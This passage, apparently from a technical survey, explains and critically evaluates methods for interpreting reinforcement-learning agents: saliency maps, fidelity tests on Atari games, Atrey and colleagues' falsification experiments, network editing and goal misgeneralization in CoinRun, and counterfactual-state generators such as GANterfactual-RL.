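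The engine was Stockfish 10, which is not a learned policy. It searches through future moves and rates the resulting positions with a heuristic. SARFA can explain Stockfish's moves because the method needs only Q-values, but those Q-values already include the results of the search. In one position, Stockfish sacrifices its queen, and the map highlights a rook and a bishop as well. Black's king has to capture the queen, after which the rook gives checkmate while the bishop guards the escape square. So if a policy looks ahead, a single-timestep explanation can highlight pieces that matter only later, though the reader has to work out the order of events. If a network chose moves without searching, its map might not highlight those pieces. Puri and colleagues do show maps for a chess agent trained by reinforcement learning, but only as illustrations.

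### Testing maps against the network

A test of a saliency map's fidelity must involve the network, not only the people who view the map. In chess, a simple test is to remove a piece and see whether the network's move changes. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) did this with models that generate images or video, fine-tuned on chess puzzles. Removing the piece that could be won lowered the strength of the image model's chosen move by 0.67, while removing another enemy piece lowered it by 0.05. The model's internal attention, which people often display as a saliency map, barely reflected this difference. The winnable piece received 1.15 times as much attention as chance would predict and the other pieces 1.05 times, and the model showed the same contrast before it had learned any chess.

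Huber and colleagues carried out the first systematic comparison of this kind for game-playing agents. They trained DQN agents on Ms. Pacman, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, and explained them with five perturbation methods:

- Occlusion Sensitivity covers one square patch at a time and records the Q-value of the chosen action.
- Noise Sensitivity is their name for the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues.
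- SARFA uses the formula above, with small black circles as the perturbation.
- RISE hides random parts of the screen many times over, and scores each pixel by the Q-values obtained while it was visible.
- LIME divides the screen into regions, hides different combinations of them, and fits a simple linear model to the results.

The first test was a sanity check. If a map reflects what the network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Huber and colleagues replaced the network's weights with random values one layer at a time, starting with the output layer, and after each step recomputed the maps for 1,000 states of each game.

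Most methods passed, but the maps from Noise Sensitivity changed relatively little when the output layer became random. This is a serious failure because that layer has the most direct influence on which action is chosen. To find the cause, Huber and colleagues first painted the circles black instead of blurring them, which made almost no difference. They then scored only the chosen action instead of all the actions together, and the maps depended far more on the output layer. The likely reason is that a random output layer still turns a big change inside the network into a big change across the outputs, though no longer in the right ones, so a score that sums over all outputs would be large in either case. This result supports the complaint that Puri and colleagues made from chess examples, at least for agents that output Q-values.

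Passing a sanity check shows only that a map depends on the network. The second test, the insertion metric, checks whether the pixels with the highest scores matter most. The experimenter starts with a screen of solid black or random noise and restores 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the screen, beginning with those the map ranks highest. After each step, the experimenter runs the network on the partly restored screen and records its output for the action it chose on the full screen. If the map is good, the output recovers quickly, and the area under the resulting curve is large.

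Huber and colleagues separately measured the Q-value, which mostly reflects how good the state is, and the advantage of the chosen action. The table gives the average area under the curve for each, with the Q-value first, when the test started from a black screen. Scores are comparable only within a game.

| Method | Ms. Pacman | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 3.08 / 1.23 | 3.16 / 0.02 | 5.65 / 0.59 | 1.01 / 0.28 |
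| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 / 0.15 | 3.04 / 0.19 | 0.58 / 0.20 | 0.73 / 0.26 |
| SARFA | 0.83 / 1.70 | 1.97 / 0.53 | 1.53 / 1.22 | 0.74 / 0.59 |
| RISE | 1.01 / 0.21 | 3.39 / 0.29 | 2.40 / 0.25 | 0.89 / 0.21 |
| LIME (one of three versions) | 2.47 / 0.67 | 6.12 / 0.71 | 3.25 / 0.26 | 1.11 / 0.29 |
| Random map | 0.53 / 0.06 | 2.13 / 0.07 | 0.51 / 0.16 | 0.56 / 0.13 |

SARFA had the best advantage score in every game except Breakout, but it was mediocre on the Q-value, where Occlusion Sensitivity did much better. The maps differed in the same way. None of the SARFA maps Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the game's score display, while the other methods regularly did. The displayed score is a good sign of how well the game is going, but it has little bearing on whether to move left or right.

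When the test started from random noise instead, random maps beat all five methods on the advantage measure in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Huber and colleagues found that a method does well mainly when it damages the screen the same way the test does. Switching SARFA from black circles to blur raised its advantage score in Ms. Pacman from −0.74 to 1.12 on the noise test and lowered it from 1.70 to 0.23 on the black test. Part of SARFA's lead in the table therefore comes from the black circles rather than the formula.

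The blurred version of SARFA allows a fairer comparison with Noise Sensitivity, which also blurs. SARFA has the higher advantage score in all four games on both tests, though the gaps on the black test are small, such as 0.23 against 0.15 in Ms. Pacman. Neither method is consistently ahead on the Q-value, as one would expect given that SARFA's formula is designed to ignore changes in the value of the whole state.

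Three further points limit what we can conclude from the ranking. Huber and colleagues chose each method's settings, from 4,918 combinations, by their scores on the insertion metric itself, and allowed at most about three seconds per map. The scores also vary greatly between states. In Breakout, SARFA's scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 1.1. Finally, in their appendix, they write K as the divergence D instead of 1 / (1 + D). If their code used that formula, a feature that affected only the chosen action would have scored 0, and the benchmark would have tested a different formula from the one Puri and colleagues proposed.

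Such tests have the same problem when applied to image classifiers. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, the result depends on the size of the altered regions, what replaces them and which output the experimenter measures. Because there was no known right answer to check against, Beylier and colleagues repeated their main findings with several saliency methods. This guards against the quirks of any one method but would not reveal an error that all of them share.

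### One map for each action

SARFA changes one feature at a time, and Puri and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores how features depend on one another. For the self-driving car that needed only one of the two items on its road sign, hiding either item alone changes nothing, so SARFA would score both 0. The Shapley value gives both items credit because it also includes the case where both are missing. The Shapley method also produces a separate map for each action, and the same two items score −0.25 for turning left.

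Exact Shapley values are hard to compute because the calculation has to cover every subset of features and every state. A Minesweeper board of 16 squares with about 175,000 states, which Beechey and colleagues describe as near the feasible limit, requires more than 11 billion terms per explanation. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces the exact calculation with two trained networks. The first estimates how likely the agent would be to take each action given only some of the features. The second is trained using the first to output the Shapley values of all features for any state and action.

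This approach fills in missing features with values from states that the agent visits, so it needs no black patches or impossible positions. But it can give credit to a feature that the policy never uses if that feature is correlated with one it does use. For example, if a Pong agent watches only the opponent's paddle, the explanation could assign part of the credit to the ball, because the paddle follows the ball. Beechey and colleagues discuss an alternative that avoids this problem by filling in features independently of one another, but it brings back states that could never occur.

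Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, train a network called VisionMask to draw the maps directly. It receives the game screen and outputs one mask per action, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Pixels with high values stay visible, and the background colour replaces the rest. The agent itself stays fixed and judges the masked screens during training, which has four aims:

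- With the mask for the chosen action, the agent should still choose that action.
- With the mask for any other action, it should be less inclined to choose it.
- With only the pixels that the mask leaves out, it should have no preference between actions.
- Each mask should cover only a small part of the screen.

Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods in six environments, including Super Mario Bros., three Atari games and a driving simulator. Their main measure, accuracy, is how often the agent chooses the same action when it sees only the masked screen. In Super Mario Bros., VisionMask scored 95.9% and SARFA 16.9%. In the driving simulator, VisionMask scored 98.1% and SARFA 97.6%.

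The large gap in Super Mario Bros. is less impressive than it looks because VisionMask's first training aim is almost the same as accuracy, whereas SARFA is not designed to produce a mask that can substitute for the screen. The insertion metric is slightly more independent of that aim. On this metric, VisionMask scored 67.6% against SARFA's 21.4% in Super Mario Bros., but only 25.8% against 25.6% in the driving simulator. Explainer, an earlier method that also learns its masks but does not contrast the actions with one another, scored 49.0% on insertion in Super Mario Bros., so learning accounts for much of the improvement over SARFA. The choice of background also matters. In a separate test on the same game, VisionMask's insertion score fell from 67.5% to 51.7% when black replaced the background colour.

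A mask for an action that the agent did not choose is trained only to steer the agent away from its actual choice. If the agent chose to run, the mask for "jump" does not have to make it jump. A viewer who compares the "run" and "jump" masks to find out why Mario ran instead of jumping may therefore read too much into the "jump" mask.

Zuo and colleagues made some of their examples more convincing by also changing the game screen. In one, Mario moves left in front of a Piranha Plant, and the mask highlights the plant. When they erased the plant, the agent jumped right instead. They also showed nine masks to 63 people, and more than 89% found them helpful for understanding the agent's decisions. But the participants saw only VisionMask's maps and gave yes-or-no answers, so we can't tell whether they would have found another method's maps, or convincing but false ones, just as helpful.

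## Testing the stories told from saliency maps

The insertion metric checks whether the pixels that a saliency map highlights matter to the network. People usually want to know what the agent is doing, and they conclude from the map, for example, that a Breakout agent aims at its tunnel or that a ship in Space Invaders tracks its target. Such conclusions can be false even if the map ranks every pixel correctly. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen collected such claims from the literature, then tested three hypotheses of their own by changing the game and recomputing the maps.

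### Forty-six claims

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers that cited the original work on gradient maps, blur maps, object maps or maps built from a network's attention layers. In 11 of them they found 46 claims that used a saliency map as evidence about an agent's behaviour. All 46 equated the highlighted region with the agent's focus, and 40 also offered an explanation of the behaviour. Only 3 had further experimental support.

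Two of those three supported claims came from the same study. Object maps had suggested that a Ms. Pacman agent was memorising positions, so the researchers put an extra pellet beside its usual route, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned a triangular formation of Space Invaders upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left as before and failed to clear the screen. The third claim, from another study, was that a Seaquest agent seemed not to have learned to bring its submarine up for air. The researchers ran more games and found that the agent did mostly die of suffocation.

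The survey's count is a little harsh because it marks all eight claims from Greydanus and colleagues as untested and leaves out their hint-pixel experiment. However, that experiment showed that saliency maps can find a planted cue, which does little to support the claims about aiming and tunnelling.

Some claims are also hard to test as worded. Zahavy and colleagues wrote that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver, misunderstood it as an enemy and shot at it. Atrey and colleagues doubt that any experiment could disprove such a "misunderstanding". The claim becomes testable if it is reworded to say that the agent treats divers as enemies. Replacing a diver with an enemy of the same size should then leave the agent's Q-values nearly unchanged. Another claim on the list, that an Enduro agent "celebrates in advance" when the highlight moves from the cars to the mileage counter, is harder to reword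 in a testable way.

### Changing the picture or changing the game

An Atari game draws each picture from an internal state that includes the position of every object. A blur alters only the picture, usually into one the game would never draw, so the network may respond in ways that have little to do with normal play. The claim that the agent aims at tunnels is about the game itself, which the blur leaves unchanged.

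Atrey and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of change that an experimenter can make:

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Same | Same | Adding noise too faint for a person to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Change | Same | Mirroring the brick wall in Breakout |
| Fat-hand | Change | Change | Change | Moving the player to a new position |

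"Fat hand" is a term from research on causation for an experimenter who accidentally changes more than they intended. Blurring is a distortion. The choice between the other two labels depends on the concept, since mirroring the brick wall preserves "a tunnel" but not "a tunnel on the left".

A change to the game state also lasts beyond a single frame. If an experimenter deletes an alien from the game, play continues without it, and any effect on the agent's behaviour can show up over the following timesteps. An alien that is only blurred in one frame is still there in the next and can still fire. Atrey and colleagues changed the game state using Toybox, a reimplementation of several Atari games that lets an experimenter set the state directly.

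They also propose a template for claims:

{objects} are salient ⇒ the agent has learned {representation}, resulting in {behaviour}

For Breakout, the claim becomes that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly built tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to send the ball towards it. To use the template, the researcher must name a behaviour that should appear if the claim is true. The claim also combines three statements, each of which can be false independently of the others, so an experiment that measures only saliency does not test the behaviour.

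### A tunnel in a new place

All the agents learned with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, and had no memory. For each altered state, Atrey and colleagues computed gradient, blur and object maps and averaged the saliency over a box around each object of interest.

Atrey et al. (2020) started with a Breakout frame in which the tunnel was strongly salient. They reasoned that if the agent had learned to aim at tunnels, the saliency should follow the tunnel when it moves. They shifted the whole brick pattern sideways by varying amounts, and the tunnel became less salient as it moved left and more salient as it moved right. To check whether this was because the paddle was on the right, they repeated the test with the ball and paddle on the far left, and they also mirrored the entire scene. The original pattern of saliency did not reappear around the tunnel in either case. They concluded that the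 tunnel's saliency depended heavily on its position.

The reasoning holds only if a tunnel would have the same saliency everywhere for an agent with a general concept of tunnels, which need not be true. A critic could recognise tunnels anywhere and raise its estimate by 5 points times the chance that the ball will go through. If the ball is heading for the tunnel, the chance might be 0.8, and hiding the tunnel would lower the estimate by 4. If the tunnel is on the other side, the chance might be 0.2, and hiding it would lower the estimate by 1. The blur score is half the squared change, so it would be 8 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, although the critic applies the same concept in both.

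Mirroring the whole scene is a better test because the ball is then as well placed to reach the tunnel as before, provided that its direction of travel is mirrored too. The result is good evidence that this network does not treat left and right alike. That counts against the claim that it has learned about tunnels in general. However, the agent may rarely have met a tunnel on the other side, and it might still aim at the one it usually digs. The experiment cannot show whether it does, because it measured the saliency of the moved tunnels, not whether the agent sent the ball towards them.

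### A false score

In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. Because Amidar is deterministic, an agent could use the score to track how far through a familiar route it is. Atrey and colleagues therefore hypothesized that the agent uses the score as a guide and so follows similar paths from game to game.

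They falsified the display in four ways and recorded the first 1,000 timesteps of play, averaging over 50 samples. The agent collected less reward under every change, typically because it died early, and how much less depended on the change. The saliency of the score, however, followed nearly the same course as in normal play. For each change, they then correlated the difference in reward with the difference in saliency:

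| Change to the displayed score | Object maps | Blur maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 timesteps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number every 5 to 20 timesteps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counts down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The paper describes the correlations for object maps as insignificant in all cases but one, but its table gives p-values below 0.001 for every change except the fixed score. The correlations are still weak. Even a correlation of 0.274 means that one quantity accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation in the other. Part of the correlation may come from the method. When an agent died, the researchers froze its reward and set its saliency to zero for the remaining timesteps, so an early death altered both quantities.

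The experiment shows that similar saliency can accompany very different behaviour. This is possible because saliency measures how sensitive the output is to an input, and the output can change a great deal while that sensitivity stays the same. For the pole on the cart, for example, the gradient is (1, 0.5) in every state, whether the policy pushes left or right.

The maps correctly marked the score as important, since agents shown a false score died sooner, as one would expect if the policy depended on it. But the maps could not show how the agent used the score. The display could be salient whether the agent used the score as an index into a lookup table or as a rough measure of progress through the level. The four changes to the score suggest an answer, because the two that destroyed the order of the numbers did the most damage, but that evidence comes from the rewards, not the maps.

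### Enemies near and far

While watching the Amidar maps, Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies close to the player were more salient. Their third hypothesis was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoided collisions. They first checked the impression by comparing each enemy's distance from the player with its object saliency over 1,000 frames. Three of the five enemies showed no significant correlation, and the other two showed correlations with opposite signs (0.119 and −0.275). They then moved salient enemies nearer to the player or farther away. This had no significant effect for any enemy, with correlations between −0.063 and 0.039.

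The paper reports the same outcome for blur maps, but in its appendix all five correlations from ordinary play are negative and highly significant, ranging from −0.191 to −0.320. For these maps, nearer enemies did tend to be more salient, as they had seemed to be. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, four of the correlations were no longer significant and the fifth was −0.126, so changing the distance had little effect on saliency. Distance and saliency could both depend on location, for example if enemies tend to catch up with the player at junctions where the policy is sensitive to any disturbance.

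The fifth enemy also had the most data, so there may have been too little to detect a weak effect for the other four. The researchers again did not measure the behaviour that the hypothesis describes. An agent might dodge nearby enemies well even if their saliency does not rise as they approach.

### How far the result reaches

Atrey and colleagues tested only two games and one training algorithm, which is a narrow base. They in effect acknowledge this by calling their choice of model arbitrary and presenting the method as the main contribution. Their results also do not refute the particular claims made by Greydanus and colleagues, whose Breakout agent had a recurrent memory. An agent without memory responds to an altered state as if it had always been that way, but a recurrent agent would still carry a hidden state from before the change, and its memory of the old tunnel would conflict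 with the new one on the screen. Atrey and colleagues say this is why repeated changes would work poorly with recurrent agents.

The recommendation to use saliency maps for exploration and not as explanations depends less on the exact results than on the survey, which found that hardly anyone had tested the stories told from the maps. In each of the three cases, the obvious story also went beyond the evidence. The map was still useful for suggesting the displayed-score experiment, since few people would have thought to show the agent a false score if the map hadn't highlighted it.

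### Editing the network

A researcher can also alter the network instead of the game. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding RL Vision* with an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin. The game generates every level at random. The agent has no memory and receives a single 64 × 64 pixel image, with its speed drawn in one corner.

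Hilton and colleagues explained the critic's value estimate in terms of activity inside the network, where one layer turned out to recognise objects. Write A(x) for the activations of that layer when the input is x, and F for the rest of the network, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). The attribution is

A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

This formula multiplies each activation by its average slope as all the activations rise together from zero to their actual values. The products add up exactly to V(x) − F(0). A linear function has constant slopes, so the formula gives the same products of slope and input as in the pole example, 0.02 and −0.05, which add up to the score of −0.03.

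An automatic procedure then grouped the layer's activations into a few features. The researchers labelled each feature by looking at the image patches that activated it most, and found features for buzzsaws, coins and enemies moving left, among others. Buzzsaws usually lowered the value estimate and coins usually raised it.

To test the labels, they made the agent blind to one feature at a time. If v is the direction in the layer's activations that corresponds to buzzsaws, multiplying the next layer's weights by

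P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

removes everything that the next layer would have received along v and leaves the other directions intact. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused each failure:

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Blind to buzzsaws | Blind to enemies moving left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
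| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Each edit caused the failures that its label predicts and few others. Enemies can turn round, which can explain the increase in collisions with enemies moving right. These results are much stronger evidence than a highlighted buzzsaw in a video. They show that the policy uses the feature to avoid buzzsaws over whole levels, even though the researchers found the feature by explaining the critic.

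It also shows that the explanation was incomplete. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent hit one in 32.20% of levels, compared with 12.76% for the edited agent. Repeating the edit did not get them beyond about 50% blindness without harming the agent's other abilities. The network evidently had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the attribution missed.

They used the same tools to study individual failures, and often had to go through the preceding frames to understand them. In one failure, a moving enemy temporarily hid a buzzsaw, and the agent, which could not remember the buzzsaw, jumped too far to the right. When the buzzsaw came back into view, it was too late to change course. A saliency map for the moment of the mistake could not highlight the buzzsaw because it was not in the picture, so explaining the jump requires knowing that the buzzsaw was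 there.

### The coin and the wall

Hilton and colleagues pointed out that the separate contributions of the coin and the long wall are ambiguous, because both appear at the end of every level. If the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, a network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The two networks would give almost the same estimates in normal play, but the wall's attribution would be positive in the first and negative in the second.

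Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated the two by training agents on normal levels and then putting the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. The same group tested the model that Hilton and colleagues had published. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) reports that this agent also ran past the coin unless it happened to bump into it, although its attribution maps had given the coin positive attribution. Jacob Hilton agreed in a comment that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level. He added that the model had been trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the test levels were unfamiliar in more ways than the coin's position.

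*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a successful replication. Agents that ignored the coin still sometimes got it, since it often lay in their path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a normally trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding hazards.

Langosco and colleagues then compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. To help find what raised the estimate there, they made gradient maps, which highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. They noted that they could not rule out some role for the coin from the maps alone.

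The researchers tested whether the agent's goal was to reach the wall by making the wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through the wall in all 114 cases in which it got that far. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall. Even an accurate map of the critic's output would have given the wrong reason for the agent's actions.

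### Saliency per object, tracked over training

Beylier and colleagues accept Atrey and colleagues' criticism and propose a procedure that includes the checks. They turn the maps into numbers, compare agents trained under different conditions, track those numbers during training, measure the agents' behaviour, and repeat the analysis with other saliency methods.

Their basic quantity is an attention profile, which gives each object a share of the saliency. In its simplest form, the score of an object o is

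h(o) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₚ Sₚ(x)

where the inner sum covers the pixels p that belong to the object, the outer sum covers a set of N = 50 inputs, and Sₚ(x) is the saliency of pixel p. The main version uses layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes an output back through the network and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, so that the total stays the same. It starts from the last hidden layer, which the actor and the critic share in the actor-critic agents. The profile therefore doesn't separate the choice of action from the estimate of value.

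The 50 inputs stay the same throughout training, so any rise in the bricks' share must come from a change in the network's weights. Using fixed inputs controls for the tendency of some saliency methods to highlight any large or sharp-edged object, but does not remove it. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in Pong, the ball's share was already higher before any training.

For Breakout, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms. Early in training, before scores had risen much, the saliency of all the agents shifted from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle. DQN and QR-DQN, a variant that learns a distribution of returns, ended with about 60% of the saliency on the bricks, and their agents failed when the bricks were recoloured. A2C and PPO ended with about 20%, and their agents played as before. As a control, the researchers recoloured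 a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks, which had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

In Atrey and colleagues' terms, recolouring is a distortion, since the bricks stay where they are. But it lasts for the whole game and the outcome is the score, so it tests whether the agents can still play. It does not show what they had learned about the bricks. They might have used the layout of the wall, or the unfamiliar shade of grey might simply have disrupted their play.

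Beylier and colleagues also looked for the cause of the difference. DQN and QR-DQN store past experience in a replay buffer and learn from it many times, while A2C and PPO learn from recent play. They varied the size of the buffer from 100 to 1,000,000 stored steps. With large buffers, the bricks' share rose from about 25% to about 60%, and DQN agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker for QR-DQN, and the test used only three agents per setting. Still, it links a training choice to a weakness in the finished policy, which no map of a single frame could do.

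### Two balls and moving buttons

The second case study uses a custom version of Pong with two balls. In one variant, only the first ball gives rewards and the second is a distraction. In the other, the agent also gains a point for hitting the second ball and loses one for missing it. The two variants look the same, so differences between their saliency profiles are unlikely to come from the size or colour of the objects. Agents trained with the distraction had more saliency on the first ball, and agents rewarded for both had more on the second.

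Beylier and colleagues then put 20 agents from each variant through 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball with the larger share of saliency, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this. Someone who knew the rewards might have predicted these preferences without any maps. Less obviously, agents trained with the distraction kept some saliency on the useless ball and sometimes played it.

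The researchers interpret this as misplaced attention, but the second ball may have been useful. Both balls start in the middle of the screen and move at the same speed in the same horizontal direction, one upwards and one downwards. Until a paddle hits one of them, either ball's height determines the other's. An agent could therefore use the second ball as a cue, much as other Pong agents use the opponent's paddle. Hiding the second ball would help show whether this happens.

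The third study uses a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. A display shows a colour, and the arm has four seconds to press the matching button. The agent receives images and proprioception, which is information about its own joints and muscles. Agents trained with fixed buttons relied more on proprioception than on vision, as if they were pressing the buttons from muscle memory. To test this idea, Beylier and colleagues trained other agents with buttons whose positions shifted at random by 10 centimetres. Saliency on the buttons was significantly higher for these agents than for those trained with fixed buttons (p = 0.009, ten agents per group).

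This evidence is weaker than the Breakout result. Agents with moving buttons averaged −4.5, against 76.4 for those with fixed buttons, so the comparison is between agents that had barely learned the task and agents that had mastered it. When the researchers repeated the analysis with gradient maps, the difference was in the same direction but inconclusive. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for the agents trained with fixed ones. If they kept pressing the old positions, that would show they had memorized the movements.

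All these profiles show change over training, not over the steps of an episode. In another of the arm's tasks, it has to reach for a joystick and then park a remote-controlled car. Beylier and colleagues describe a "reaching phase" dominated by proprioception and a "completion phase" in which vision becomes more important. These are stages of learning, although they sound like stages of a single attempt. The agent first earned most of its reward by getting closer to the joystick and only later by parking the car. A trained agent might well rely on its joints until it has the joystick and then on the image of the car, but the profile would average both parts of the episode into one number for each sense.

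## Counterfactual states: what would have to differ for another action

A counterfactual state is an altered copy of the real state in which the policy chooses a different action. It is meant to show whether the agent would have acted differently if part of the state had changed, whereas a saliency map can only show which parts the policy is sensitive to. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Ms. Pacman. The agent doesn't take the shortest path to a pill in the top right corner, and a viewer can't tell whether it is avoiding a ghost or has failed to find the path. In the counterfactual state, the ghost is missing and the agent takes the shortest path, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

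### Close, valid and realistic

Suppose the policy π chose action a in state s, and someone asks why it did not choose a′. Finding a counterfactual state s′ is then an optimisation problem:

minimise d(s, s′), subject to π(s′) = a′ and s′ being realistic

Keeping the distance d small excludes differences unrelated to the action. Researchers use the term "validity" for the condition π(s′) = a′, which means that the policy chooses action a′ in the counterfactual state s′. Realism is harder to define because nobody has a formula for the images a game can produce.

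An early method for classifiers, which Gajcin and Dusparic review, did without realism. It minimised

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the classifier, y′ is the desired output, and λ sets how much extra distance the search accepts to get nearer to that output. For the pole on the cart this would be enough, since there are only two inputs and any nearby pair of values describes a possible pole.

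A counterfactual game screen can be close to the original and change the action, yet explain nothing to a viewer. Suppose a network receives 6,400 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and its chosen action leads the next best by 0.5. Suppose also that a pixel changes this lead by 0.02 per unit of brightness on average. If every pixel changes by 0.004, about one grey level in 256, in whichever direction reduces the lead, the lead falls by 6,400 × 0.02 × 0.004 = 0.51. The network then chooses another action, although a person would see no difference between the two images. Such an image is called an adversarial example.

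*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) tests an existing method that alters pixels directly. Even after an extensive search over the method's settings, the Atari frames it produced were either identical to the originals or covered in "snow". An earlier version of the work, *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019), considers methods that replace or fill in regions of an image, which easily produce frames that break the rules of the game.

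### Drawing a frame from the action probabilities

Olson and colleagues instead trained a network to generate whole game frames. They first split the trained policy network in two. The first part, A, turns the last four frames, s, into a list of 256 numbers, z = A(s). The second part, the final layer, turns z into a probability for each action, π(z). The final layer receives only z, so a change in the frames can affect the action only by changing z.

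The drawing network consists of an encoder and a generator. The encoder E compresses the current frame into 16 numbers, and the generator G learns to redraw the frame from those numbers and the action probabilities:

G(E(s), π(z)) ≈ s

With this goal alone, the generator would rely entirely on E(s), and changing the action probabilities would not change the frame. Olson and colleagues therefore added a third network, the discriminator, trained to predict the action probabilities from E(s). They trained the encoder to make these predictions as uncertain as possible, so it learned to leave out whatever reveals the action. The generator then has to restore that part of the frame from π(z). A setting controls how strongly training enforces this. Too low a value leaves the counterfactual frames almost unchanged, and too high a value distorts them.

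The search for a counterfactual takes place in another, more compact space, because many lists of 256 numbers never arise in play and searching through them could produce unrealistic frames. A pair of networks called a Wasserstein autoencoder learns a function C that compresses z into 128 numbers and a function R that restores it. Olson and colleagues checked that the agent scored as well as before when it chose its actions from R(C(z)) instead of z.

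To explain a state, the method starts from the point C(z) and uses gradient descent to find the point w that minimises

‖w − C(z)‖² + log(1 − π(R(w), a′))

The first term grows with the distance from the start, and the second falls as a′ becomes more probable. The method then computes the action probabilities at w and gives them, together with the original E(s), to the generator, which produces the counterfactual frame.

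This procedure only loosely solves the original problem. It replaces the requirement that the policy choose a′ with a sum of two terms, so the search may stop before a′ becomes the top action or continue well past that point. The generator receives only one probability per action from the search (six in Space Invaders) and draws the kind of frame that went with such probabilities in recorded play. It may therefore draw an object that tends to appear when the agent takes a certain action, even if the object has no influence on that action. The method never runs the policy on the finished frame to check which action it chooses.

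Some of the counterfactual states are easy to interpret. In Q*bert, where the character changes the colour of squares by landing on them, the agent would jump to the upper left if the square on the upper right had already changed. In Seaquest, the submarine would turn round and fire if an enemy appeared on the left. But another Seaquest frame contains two submarines, which never happened in the training data. Small objects such as shots also disappear occasionally, even though Olson and colleagues adjusted the training to preserve them. Losing small objects would matter a great deal in Pong, where the ball is only a few pixels wide.

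### Finding the agent that cannot see its ship

Olson and colleagues asked 30 people who were not experts in machine learning to judge how realistic their frames looked. After playing Space Invaders for five minutes, each person rated 30 images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, counterfactual frames 4.00, and frames from a simplified generator 1.93. The difference between real and counterfactual frames was not statistically significant, but this does not prove that people could not tell them apart, since the averages differed by nearly a full point.

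A second study tested whether counterfactual states help people identify a flawed agent. The researchers trained one Space Invaders agent normally and another with its own ship masked out of its input. The two had almost the same average score. Sixty non-experts watched a video of each agent, then said which one had a malfunction and which object it could not see. Next they studied ten states from each agent. Each state appeared beside its counterfactual and an image that highlighted the differences, and the participants ticked the objects the agent seemed to pay attention to. Finally, they saw a chart of their ticks and answered the same two questions again.

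Half of the participants saw generated counterfactuals. The other half saw frames from a nearest-neighbour baseline, which searched 25 million recorded timesteps for the most similar z at which the agent had taken a different action.

| Counterfactuals shown | Found the flawed agent before | Found it after | Named the flaw after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Nearest recorded frame | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

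Nobody had named the flaw correctly from the videos alone. The baseline frames were always genuine, but many were far from the state being explained, with aliens added or removed or a new game started. Olson and colleagues conclude that giving no explanation is better than giving a bad one, although the drop from 19 to 14 was not significant. Elsewhere in the paper, they say the baseline significantly helped people find the flawed agent, but their table contradicts this.

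The improvement from 17 to 27 is large, but it doesn't show that people understood any single action. The flawed agent's ship didn't move in any of its counterfactuals. One such example would reveal little, since a counterfactual is supposed to leave most things unchanged. The pattern appears over ten examples, and the chart made it easier to see. For the flawed agent, Olson and colleagues also raised the setting that forces changes into the frame to 100, from the 50 they used for most agents, so that the changes would be visible.

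### Each action as an image domain

Huber and colleagues' method, GANterfactual-RL, generates counterfactual states by image translation. Other researchers had trained networks to turn horses into zebras in pictures without changing the background. In GANterfactual-RL, the frames in which the agent chooses a given action form a domain, as the horse pictures do. To explain why the agent went left and not up, the network translates the frame from the "left" domain into the "up" domain.

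The method uses StarGAN, an existing design in which one generator handles every pair of domains. A discriminator learns to tell real frames from generated ones and to predict which action the agent takes in a frame. The generator has three aims:

- The discriminator should take the new frame for a real one.
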